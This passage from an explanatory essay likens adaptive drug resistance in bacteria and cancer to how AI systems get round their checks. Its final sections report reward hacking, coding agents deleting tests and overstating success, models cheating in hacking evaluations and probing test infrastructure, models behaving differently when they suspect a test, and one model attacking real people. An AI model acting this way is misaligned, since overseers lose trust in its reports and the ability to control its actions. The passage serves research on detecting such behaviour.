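The process also wastes useful mutations. In the ciprofloxacin experiment, some of the most resistant mutants arose behind the advancing front and stayed there, surrounded by relatives that had already used up the nutrients. When the researchers moved a few of these mutants ahead of the front, they grew at a dose where the front itself could not. A planner would have sent them forward.

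### An adaptive attacker made of oblivious parts

Each bacterium resembles the oblivious adversary of algorithm theory, because its genes were settled before the drug arrived. The population is adaptive, because each new generation consists of variations on the survivors, so what it tries next depends on how the defense responded to earlier tries. In terms of the four questions from the opening section:

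- **Design knowledge:** none. Nothing in the population represents how the drug works.
- **Feedback:** survival and growth. Bacteria that die leave no record, so the population keeps producing mutations that have already failed.
- **Search budget:** very large. Luria's bigger cultures held about 34 billion bacteria in 10 milliliters of broth. At the rate above, one such culture would produce about 150 mutations to resistance.
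- **Foresight:** none. A mutation spreads if it helps now, whatever it leads to later.

Evolved resistance works much like the program described earlier, which makes random changes to a message and keeps whichever version got furthest. The search attacks on language models use a similar loop, but a language model writes the variations and can learn from the failures. Evolution can't learn this way, but it compensates by making far more tries. A drug can therefore face an adaptive attack even though there is no attacker to understand it.

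### A trap made of two drugs

Foresight matters when a mutation that helps now is harmful later. In collateral sensitivity, for example, becoming resistant to one drug makes cells more vulnerable to another.

Suppose an infection holds steady at a million bacteria, one of which is resistant to drug A. At the dose the patient can tolerate, drug A slows ordinary bacteria to one division every two hours without killing them, while resistant bacteria divide every hour. Drug B has little effect on ordinary bacteria but kills all bacteria resistant to A.

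The doctor starts with drug A. Every two hours the resistant bacteria double twice and the ordinary ones once, so the ratio of resistant to ordinary bacteria doubles. After 40 hours it has doubled 20 times, and about half the population is resistant. After 100 hours it has doubled 50 times, and the resistant bacteria outnumber the ordinary ones by about a billion to one. A population of a million then has about a 0.1% chance of containing any ordinary bacteria. The doctor then switches to drug B, and the infection dies out.

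A planner who controlled all the bacteria and knew that B was coming would have refused the first step, because the ordinary bacteria could have survived both drugs, though they would have grown more slowly. If only one bacterium had this foresight, it would not have been enough, since its resistant neighbors would still have outgrown it.

The trap fails if some bacteria acquire a further mutation that lets them survive drug B. If this mutation occurs in one division in 10 billion, a population of a million has at most about a 1% chance of containing such a bacterium after 100 hours. A population of a billion would contain about ten. Large populations can therefore survive by chance, so a trap works best on a small infection or with a third drug in reserve.

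Doctors also can't count on finding a suitable pair of drugs. *Experimental evolution under colistin selection increases colistin minimum inhibitory concentration*, a 2026 study using a smaller version of the giant plate, found that *E. coli* became more resistant to the antibiotic colistin without any detectable change in its response to other drugs. *Clonal evolution in gastrointestinal cancers* describes using one treatment to make a tumor more vulnerable to the next, but says this should still be considered investigational in the cancers it covers.

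### Keeping some of the tumor alive

Doctors have gone further with adaptive therapy, which doesn't need a second drug. Standard treatment gives the highest dose a patient can tolerate until the tumor starts growing again. This kills the drug-sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones with no competition for space and nutrients. Adaptive therapy stops the drug early, so enough sensitive cells survive to slow the growth of the resistant ones.

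The model behind the main trial describes this competition with an equation. If there are S sensitive and R resistant cells, then

growth of R = r × R × (1 − (R + α × S)/K),

where r is the fastest rate at which resistant cells can grow, K is the number of cells the tissue can support, and α is how strongly each sensitive cell holds back the resistant ones. Take K = 10,000, R = 100 and α = 2. With 5,000 sensitive cells, the bracket equals −0.01, so the resistant population shrinks slightly. If the drug reduces the sensitive cells to 1,000, the bracket rises to 0.79, and the resistant cells grow at 79% of their fastest rate. The model assumes that the drug doesn't harm resistant cells at all, so its only effect on them is to remove their competitors.

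*Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) reports a small trial in men with advanced prostate cancer. Abiraterone blocks the production of testosterone, which most prostate cancer cells need. The doctors stopped the drug once a patient's PSA, a blood protein that roughly indicates the amount of cancer, fell below half its starting level. They resumed it when the PSA had climbed back.

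The results for 17 patients on adaptive therapy and 16 on continuous treatment were:

| | Adaptive | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until the cancer progressed | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Patients without progression at the last report | 4 | 0 |

The adaptive group was off the drug for 46% of the time on average. These are large differences, but the trial was not randomized. The researchers picked the comparison group from hospital records of patients who would have qualified for the trial but chose standard treatment, and these patients may differ in ways the records don't show. The size of the benefit is also uncertain because there were so few patients. The 95% confidence interval for the death rate in the adaptive group runs from 20% to 83% of the rate in the comparison group. *Response to Mistry* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues,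 2021) defended the analysis of the trial's early results against criticism from other researchers.

Earlier trials had also paused hormone treatment, but on a fixed schedule, and according to *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* this made little or no difference to how the cancer developed. Zhang and colleagues attribute one of these failures to the first eight months of the trial, when patients took the drug without a break. In simulations, this nearly wiped out the sensitive cells, so few were left to compete with the resistant cells when the pauses began. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the same type of model that the researchers used to design their own trial.

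A randomized trial called *ANZadapt* should give a clearer answer. It compares adaptive with continuous treatment, using abiraterone or a similar drug, enzalutamide. The trial began in November 2022 with 168 participants planned, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *Phase II Randomised Controlled Trial of Patient-specific Adaptive vs. Continuous Abiraterone*. ANZUP, the cancer research group that leads the trial, lists it as in follow-up, with no results yet.

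Adaptive therapy did much worse than continuous treatment in one animal experiment. In *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer* (2026), Pressley, Cunningham and colleagues treated mice that had human lung tumors. Untreated mice lived 52 days on average, mice on adaptive therapy 127, and mice on continuous treatment 221. Several of the researchers had also worked on the prostate trial and had expected mice on adaptive therapy to live longer than those on continuous treatment.

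This is probably because the cells weren't competing much. In four of the five untreated mice, the tumor's growth fitted an exponential curve better than one that levels off as space runs out. Exponential growth corresponds to a very large K in the equation above, which keeps the bracket close to 1 however many sensitive cells there are. Sparing those cells then only makes the tumor bigger.

Wu, Strobl and Scott (2026), in *Adaptive therapy and its challenges*, say that adaptive therapy needs competition between sensitive and resistant cells. Resistant cells should also be present from the start and impossible to eliminate with a maximum dose, and the drug should not push sensitive cells into a lasting drug-tolerant state. Doctors also need a reliable way to track the tumor. PSA works for prostate cancer, but most other cancers have no equivalent, so two melanoma trials are using tumor DNA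 in the blood instead.

### The advantage of moving first

In most of the security examples, the attacker gained by moving second. In *Optimizing Cancer Treatment Using Game Theory* (2019), Staňková, Brown and colleagues argued that in cancer treatment the doctor, who moves first, can have the advantage. They modeled therapy as a Stackelberg game, named after the economist who studied markets in which one firm sets its output and the others respond. The first mover, or leader, does well if it can predict the response and choose its move accordingly.

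A doctor can plan ahead, but cancer cells "can only adapt to the current and past physician's actions", as *Stackelberg Evolutionary Games of Cancer Treatment* puts it. Standard treatment wastes this advantage because the doctor gives the same drug until the tumor grows and only then changes it, responding to the tumor rather than leading it. Staňková and colleagues recommend setting a goal for the treatment, planning for resistance from the start, and using each patient's response to correct the model.

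The protocol in the prostate trial was only a partial step in this direction. The researchers used computer simulations to help design it, but during treatment it followed fixed PSA thresholds, which *The Contribution of Evolutionary Game Theory to Understanding and Treating Cancer* calls rules of thumb. In Zhang and colleagues' later simulations, patients whose cancer had progressed would have done better if doctors had always stopped the drug promptly once PSA had halved.

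In 2015 Tuomas Sandholm, a computer scientist known for poker-playing programs, proposed a more ambitious version, in which algorithms for games of many moves would compute a whole treatment plan in advance, including what to do after each possible response. A disease is at a systematic disadvantage in such a game because evolution doesn't look ahead. The plan could therefore steer the disease into a trap, where each step of evolution is an improvement at the time but the last one leaves the disease easy to treat. The two-drug example is a very short plan of this kind. A longer plan needs good estimates of which mutations can occur and what each one does, and for most diseases these estimates don't exist.

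Farmers have used a simpler way of steering evolution since the 1990s. Bt crops carry genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that make the plants poisonous to certain insects. If a whole region grows only Bt crops, only resistant insects survive to breed, and they mate with each other. US regulators have therefore required many growers to plant a refuge, an area of the same crop without the toxin, where ordinary insects can survive.

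Refuges work best when resistance is recessive, meaning an insect needs two copies of the resistance gene to survive on Bt plants. If one gene copy in a thousand is the resistant version, only about one insect in a million has two. The few that survive in the Bt field mostly mate with the far more numerous ordinary insects from the refuge. Their offspring have only one copy and die on the Bt plants. Like adaptive therapy, a refuge is meant to keep sensitive individuals alive, but it works through mating rather than competition.

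The pink bollworm, a cotton pest, evolved resistance in India, where few farmers planted refuges, and stayed susceptible in Arizona, where farmers generally planted them. The theory predicts this difference, but the comparison isn't a clean test because the two places differ in other ways.

### Responses that resemble anticipation

All these strategies assume that evolution is blind. Several discoveries since 1952 complicate this assumption.

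Bacteria can mutate faster under stress. When their DNA is damaged, many switch on the SOS response, which repairs the damage but also introduces mutations. *What is mutation?* describes how the biologist Harrison Echols thought the response gave bacteria "inducible evolution", while skeptics replied that the mutations might just be an unavoidable side effect of repair. John Cairns later suggested that starving *E. coli* might produce the particular mutations they needed.

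If starving bacteria could aim their mutations, the rest of their DNA should be unaffected. *Mutability and Importance of a Hypermutable Cell Subpopulation that Produces Stress-Induced Mutants* tested this with 3,437 mutants that had gained the ability to use lactose, a sugar, while starving. The researchers checked unrelated genes for damage and found, for example, 28 mutants that could no longer make some essential nutrient. Extrapolated to all of the DNA, the results imply one to four additional mutations, or clusters of mutations, in each mutant. Stress apparently increased the number of mutations without directing them, which in terms of the four questions gave the bacteria a larger search budget but no more foresight.

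A higher mutation rate doesn't always speed up resistance, either. On the giant plate, bacteria with a damaged proofreading gene arose at least six times and collected far more mutations than the rest, but they reached the highest dose of trimethoprim at about the same time as the others. Some mutations that seem to be responses to stress may actually predate it. *Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* used the Lederbergs' method of copying plates to trace one such group of mutations to before the stress began.

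Some bacteria can acquire immunity to a virus and pass it on to their descendants, which Luria and Delbrück ruled out in their own experiments. These bacteria use a system called CRISPR-Cas to store a piece of an invading virus's DNA and recognize that virus later. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, note that the 1943 results might have been harder to interpret with a different strain of bacteria. With CRISPR-Cas, the inherited change does depend on the particular attacker, so the bacterium is not oblivious even as an individual. But the stored DNA comes from a virus that has already attacked, and it gives no protection against an unrelated virus.

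Bet-hedging is the evolved response that looks most like foresight. Many populations of genetically identical bacteria contain a small share of dormant cells, called persisters, at any given time. Antibiotics mostly kill growing cells, so persisters survive and start growing again after the drug is gone. Dormancy resembles insurance because it slows the population's growth while the drug is absent and helps the population only later, when the drug arrives.

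A simple model shows how this can evolve without any planning. Suppose that a share d of the bacteria is dormant each day. On a day without the drug, growing bacteria multiply by g and dormant ones stay as they are, so the population multiplies by g × (1 − d) + d. On a day with the drug, only the dormant ones survive, so it multiplies by d. If the drug comes at random on a share q of days, the population grows fastest in the long run when

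d = q × g/(g − 1).

For fast-growing bacteria, g is large and the best share of persisters nearly equals the share of days with the drug. If the drug is present on one day in a hundred, about 1% of the bacteria should be dormant. Natural selection can favor this share without foresight, because lineages with too few persisters die out when the drug comes, and those with too many are outgrown the rest of the time.

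The resulting share reflects how often the threat came in the past, so it will be wrong if the threat changes. Laboratory experiments have shown both this mismatch and its correction. *Laboratory Evolution of Antimicrobial Resistance in Bacteria to Develop Rational Treatment Strategies* describes one in which *E. coli* faced repeated short, very high doses of antibiotics with time to recover in between. The 40 evolved strains had 1,000 to 10,000 times as many cells that survived such doses as their ancestors had. Pausing and resuming treatment is therefore risky, because it can select for cells that wait out the doses.

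These mechanisms were shaped by past threats and work as long as future threats resemble past ones, so they don't amount to foresight. In a familiar setting, they would be hard to distinguish from foresight, but a new sequence of drugs reveals the difference. Bacteria that had never been exposed to drug B after drug A would fall into the two-drug trap even if they had persisters and an SOS response, unless a chance mutation or a dormant cell happened to save them.

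A trap may stop working if doctors use it on everyone. Bacteria that survive the drug sequence can spread to other patients, and after enough rounds the common strains may be those that don't gain resistance to drug A in the way that makes them vulnerable to drug B, as if they had expected B. Tumors can't adapt across patients like this because, apart from a few contagious cancers in animals, a tumor dies with its host. The next patient's cancer starts from ordinary cells. It can use defenses that human cells have evolved, but it doesn't inherit adaptations from earlier tumors, so repeated use should not make a drug sequence less effective against later patients' tumors.

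## Where the workarounds of AI systems fall

AI systems also get past checks that people set for them by using workarounds, which satisfy a check or score without serving its purpose. For example, a coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests may change the tests and leave the program broken.

Workarounds arise in at least three ways. If developers train a model with a flawed grader, the training reinforces whatever exploits the flaw, much as drug resistance evolves. A model can also fail at a task, see the failure, and try something improper instead. Or it can work out what the check is and use that knowledge the first time it encounters the check, so it may succeed without any failed attempts.

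### How training reinforces a flaw

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader (a program or another language model) scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) uses a simple version in which the model writes eight answers at a time. The log-probability of each answer then changes in proportion to how far its reward, minus any penalty, is above or below the mean of the other seven.

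This rule uses only the score. If a flaw in the grader gives a bad answer a high score, training makes that answer more likely, just as it would a good one. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as an auditor that questions other models to find out whether they behave badly. They first rewarded the auditor according to how concerning its findings were. They also tried a pass-or-fail reward, using target models in which they had planted a hidden behavior. Training exploited flaws in both rewards, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it hadn't established.

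This can happen without anyone aiming for it. As a made-up example, suppose an auditor exaggerates in one report out of 1,000. In a group of eight reports on a harmless model, seven are honest and score 2, while one exaggerates and scores 8. The exaggerated report scores 6 points above the mean of the other seven, and each honest report scores about 0.86 points below the mean of its other seven. If each point changes the log-probability by 0.1, the odds of exaggerating roughly double. After ten such groups, the auditor exaggerates about half the time. Only about one group in 125 contains an exaggerated report at first, but training on 10,000 prompts would still produce about 80 such groups.

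The training process works without information about the grader's design. It receives one score per answer, often over a huge number of attempts, and it cannot plan ahead because each adjustment depends only on past scores. It can reinforce only behavior the model already shows occasionally, just as a drug can select only for mutations that occur. Unlike evolution, it also uses failures, because a low score makes the model less likely to repeat the same mistake.

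Because the training optimizes only the score, a better scoring method can fix the problem. Rosu and Wang next had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and devoted half of the training to avoiding false alarms on targets with nothing planted in them. The retrained auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with an audit quality score of 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model. The comparisons probably helped because the judge now saw an exaggerated report alongside another report on the same facts.

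### Which habits spread

Training can also spread habits that don't earn the reward themselves. Biologists describe this kind of change with the Price equation:

change in the average trait = [Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)] / (average of w).

Here z is how much of a trait a parent has, w is its number of offspring, and Δz is how much the offspring differ from the parent. The covariance measures selection, and is positive if parents with more of the trait have more offspring. The other term measures transmission, which is the change between parent and offspring. In training, answers take the place of parents, and the reward determines how much each answer counts afterward. If 10% of answers have some trait, and those answers count 1.5 times as much as the rest, selection raises the share to 14.3% in one round. This happens whether the trait caused the higher reward or merely accompanied it.

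*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to a language model learning school math. The researchers followed three features, which are patterns in the model's internal activity, over 20 training steps. They did not change how they scored each feature, so only selection could change its average level. At the start, one feature tended to accompany correct answers, another accompanied wrong ones, and the third had no clear link to either. This initial correlation indicated which way selection would move a feature, but not how far. The features leveled off early, while the model's answers kept improving.

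Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) introduces a broader framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The goal is to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits, those that conflict with what developers intend, so that developers can remove the cause rather than correct each symptom. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

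Suppose training covers 1,000 kinds of task equally. A trick that fools one particular grader is practiced in only a thousandth of the training. The habit of working out what the grader checks, and then doing that, can be practiced in all of it, so the habit may become more common than the trick even if it starts out much rarer. In an earlier toy model from *Physics of RL*, the variety needed for such a habit to dominate is related by roughly a power law to how rare the habit is at the start. In real training, honest skills such as arithmetic also carry over between tasks, so variety favors them as well as reward-seeking.

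If the prediction is right, training may produce a model that looks for the check before acting, even though training itself selects without foresight.

### Trying something else after a failure

A model can also find a workaround within a single task, without any change to its parameters. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In one session, an agent updating a set of tests deleted one it couldn't convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. In its reasoning, the agent mentioned the deletion but noted that most of the core functionality was intact. In about 2% of the sessions, an agent severely misrepresented its success.

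The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found similar behavior in tests of hacking ability. The model has to break into a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters, and rules limit what it may attack. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis sometimes tried to break the rules. Some searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked systems outside the task or probed the testing software for the answer. Models often used several methods during an evaluation, and sometimes more than one in a single attempt.

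AISI had accidentally made one task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. An impossible task is a severe test of this kind of behavior because every honest attempt fails, and after each failure the model may try something else.

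A model working on a task gets much richer feedback than a training process does. An error message may show which test failed and on which line, while a training score is only a number. The model has far fewer attempts than a training process, because one session allows perhaps dozens or hundreds of steps. It may start out knowing nothing about the check and learn about it from its failures. It can plan by writing out the likely effects of a step before taking it, but some workarounds, such as deleting a test that keeps failing, take very little foresight.

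The model normally loses what it learns this way when the session ends. But if the session is part of training and the grader counts only the remaining tests, deleting the test earns a high score. The next version of the model is then more likely to delete tests, perhaps without first trying and failing to convert them.

### Working out the check in advance

Some workarounds are not prompted by a failure. Snorkel AI's *Adapting Senior SWE-Bench for more benchmark-aware models* (2026) describes an example from a test of coding agents, in which Claude Fable 5 was working on Immich, an open-source photo program. Ten turns in, the model wrote that the task looked like a change Immich's developers had already made, and began checking whether it could get online to see their version. In Snorkel AI's first results, fewer than 1% of attempts had shown signs of reward hacking, even though the test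 allowed internet access. The company tightened the test after seeing Fable 5's behavior.

A model that works this way has a lot of design knowledge, which it reads or infers. It needs no feedback and may need only one attempt. It also shows some foresight, because it chooses an action based on how the grader will later judge that action. Such a model is adaptive in the machine-learning sense, even if it never sees a response.

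This behavior is hard to detect because a model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader do the same thing whenever the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. A model whose habits merely happen to score well doesn't qualify. To measure this, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader and observed whether the models' behavior changed in response.

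Their experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and style guides, about a world in which an automated grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite style. They also produced a set with the two preferences reversed.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set, for about 20 million tokens per copy.
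3. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared how often each copy used the style in question.

The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. If R is the share of programs that use double quotes, the result is

R(grader prefers double, users prefer single) − R(grader prefers single, users prefer double).

A positive difference means the model follows the grader's preference. The researchers subtract log-odds rather than percentages because a style that already appears in 95% of programs can rise by at most five percentage points.

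The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, never what AI models do, so the model can't imitate behavior it has read about. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but the model might not have believed them, or might have thought it was being tested. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict of this kind as a test and submitted the code that users would prefer.

Using opposite preferences also solved a problem from early trials, in which the documents described one party at a time. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. A model might likewise follow a grader's preference because it assumes that users share it. Documents stating that the grader and the users disagree rule out this innocent explanation.

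Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose during the run. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

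The most worrying result came from a test in which the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often each version of the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
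|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Compared with the documents about honesty, the documents about finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early version and multiplied them by about 68 for the late version. The difference between the columns is more informative than the percentages, because both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate of broken promises well below its rate without them. The researchers suspect that exposure to so much text about honesty made the model more honest overall.

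Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues also tested a copy of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit flawed tests. Its behavior shifted toward the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 points for the ordinary model.

These results come mainly from coding tasks and models without safety training, so they don't measure how the released o3 behaves. The researchers also can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favored the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always produce reward-seeking. The amount and type of training may matter, but two studies of different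 models aren't enough to tell which of the two does.

### What recognizing a test shows about conduct

A test is also a check, and a model may recognize that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

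A figure like this measures how often a model suspects a test, not how well it can tell tests from real use. Suppose one session in 100 is a test, and a model suspects a test in 96% of tests but also in half of its ordinary sessions. Only about 2% of the sessions it suspects are then tests. To know how well a model recognizes tests, evaluators also need to know how often it suspects one in ordinary sessions.

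A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic found four incidents in which a configuration error let Claude models reach the open internet during tests of their hacking ability. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access.

Even a model that correctly recognizes a test may behave as it would anywhere else. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize a test, from evaluation invariance, behaving the same whether or not the model believes it is being tested. According to cheema, Anthropic found signs inside Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The 43% figure is closer to a measure of behavior than the 96%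 figure is, but it doesn't show whether the test made the model's choices better or worse, or by how much. cheema criticizes Anthropic for publishing little or nothing on this effect.

Evaluators shouldn't dismiss bad behavior just because the model thought that nothing was real, as an incident in July 2026 shows. During one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't fully explain what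 it did. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Good behavior in a test is just as hard to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in tests following the incident, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason. Training may have improved the models' conduct, or the models may have become better at noticing when they are being tested. Both explanations predict good scores, so more tests of the same kind won't show which is right.

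### Telling selection from planning

Experiments that change one thing at a time can do better. The three sources of workarounds lead to different predictions:

| What the tester does | Habit from training | Revision after a failure | Working out the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents a check with an unfamiliar flaw | Usually no success | Success only after failed tries | Possible success on the first try |
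| Changes only the description of the check | No consistent change | Little change before the first failure | Behavior follows the description |
| Continues training with the same grader | Gradual rise | No rise needed | No rise needed |

Fooling an unfamiliar check is evidence that a model adapts only if a habit learned in training would not also fool that check. A model that has learned to praise its own work may fool a new grader on the first attempt because many graders are susceptible to praise. Fable 5's search for the Immich developers' solution may likewise reflect a habit, because the model could have learned to look for published solutions during training. Højmark and colleagues' invented preferences are better evidence of adaptation. The documents changed what the late version of o3 believed the grader rewarded, and its behavior changed accordingly, even though it had never been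 rewarded in training for following those documents.

Changing only the description is an easier experiment. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude models on a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without this line at the start: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate went from 57% to 53%. The shortcut was equally available in both versions of the task, so Fable 5.2 must have been responding to the added line.

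This doesn't prove that the model reasoned about the test. Training might have taught it a habit of behaving well whenever the word "benchmark" appears. A tester could check this by describing the same benchmark in unfamiliar words, or by adding a line that uses the word but states that the benchmark rewards shortcuts. Højmark and colleagues' method includes a similar control, in which the opposite description has to produce the opposite behavior. peralice, who spent only a couple of days on the work, calls the findings very tentative and had picked the line because it seemed the most telling of several changes in an earlier experiment. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, so its low rate of cheating in obvious traps may not carry over to real work.

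A gradual rise during training points to selection, but other things change too. The model may become more capable, for instance, and so better at finding shortcuts. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* uses a design that could help separate these effects. It trains two copies of a model. The first earns a reward 90% of the time for a particular answer and 10% of the time for any other. The second copy receives the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answers. The two copies came to answer differently, even though they got equal amounts of training and reward. Using this design to study a workaround would show whether the reward had selected for it or whether it would have appeared with training anyway.

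Variation between identical runs is another clue, as it was in Luria and Delbrück's experiment with bacterial cultures. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model 60 times from the same starting point, on the same prompts in the same order, and had it grade its own answers from 0 to 9. Each run produced 38,400 answers over 600 steps. The resulting models behaved very differently. Some produced claims of having feelings, one produced hyphenated word salad, and one described its answer as complete, well structured and worth full marks. If the starting model had already inferred that praising its answers would raise its grades, most runs should have produced self-praise. The variety suggests that small differences in early answers determined what the rewards later reinforced. Zhong describes this as mostly a toy project, and larger models may vary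 less.

The o3 results combine two of these patterns. The tendency to side with the grader rose over the training run, which suggests that training selected for it. But the version from late in training could also apply that tendency to preferences it had only read about. Its behavior can therefore involve both selection and planning. Selection can explain how the tendency arose, while the model's beliefs about the grader explain what it does on a given occasion.

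### Whether such a system is an adversary

Most of the workarounds above don't require an AI system to want people to fail, which is what the word "adversary" usually implies. Rosu and Wang's auditor learned to exaggerate because exaggeration scored well, and the agent that deleted a test was trying to finish its user's task. AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying deceptive intent, and notes that models often described their actions as allowed, possibly because they genuinely misunderstood.

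Even a model that deliberately pursues a high score may have no aim opposed to its developers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes reward-seekers, which want a high reward on the current task, from schemers, which pursue longer-term aims of their own and behave well only to advance them. It also describes related motives that carry different risks. Developers who treat all of these systems as enemies might choose the wrong remedy, such as adding guards around a bad grader when a better grader would have removed the reason for the workaround.

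A defense can fail whatever the attacker's motives. A broken program that passes its tests is still broken, whether the agent that wrote it was malicious, confused or following a trained habit. The formal definitions of adversaries in algorithm theory and cryptography don't mention motives, and bacteria defeat drugs without having motives. A developer who tests a grader only on last year's workarounds is likely to miss new ones that models learn in this year's training.

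The reply is convincing on the question of how hard to test a check. Training provides the huge search budget, a model working on a task gets detailed feedback, and a model that recognizes the check knows something about its design. A developer can face all three in the same system, and none of them requires the system to be hostile.

Motives still matter for predicting what happens after the developer fixes the flaw. If a workaround is only a habit that one grader reinforced, correcting the grader and retraining may remove it. A reward-seeker may look for another flaw, because it was trying to satisfy the grader rather than repeat a particular trick. A model that satisfies graders to achieve some other goal has no reason to continue once they can no longer affect that goal. Højmark and colleagues' measurement can't distinguish this model from one that values reward for its own sake, because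 both try to satisfy the grader as long as they believe it is there.
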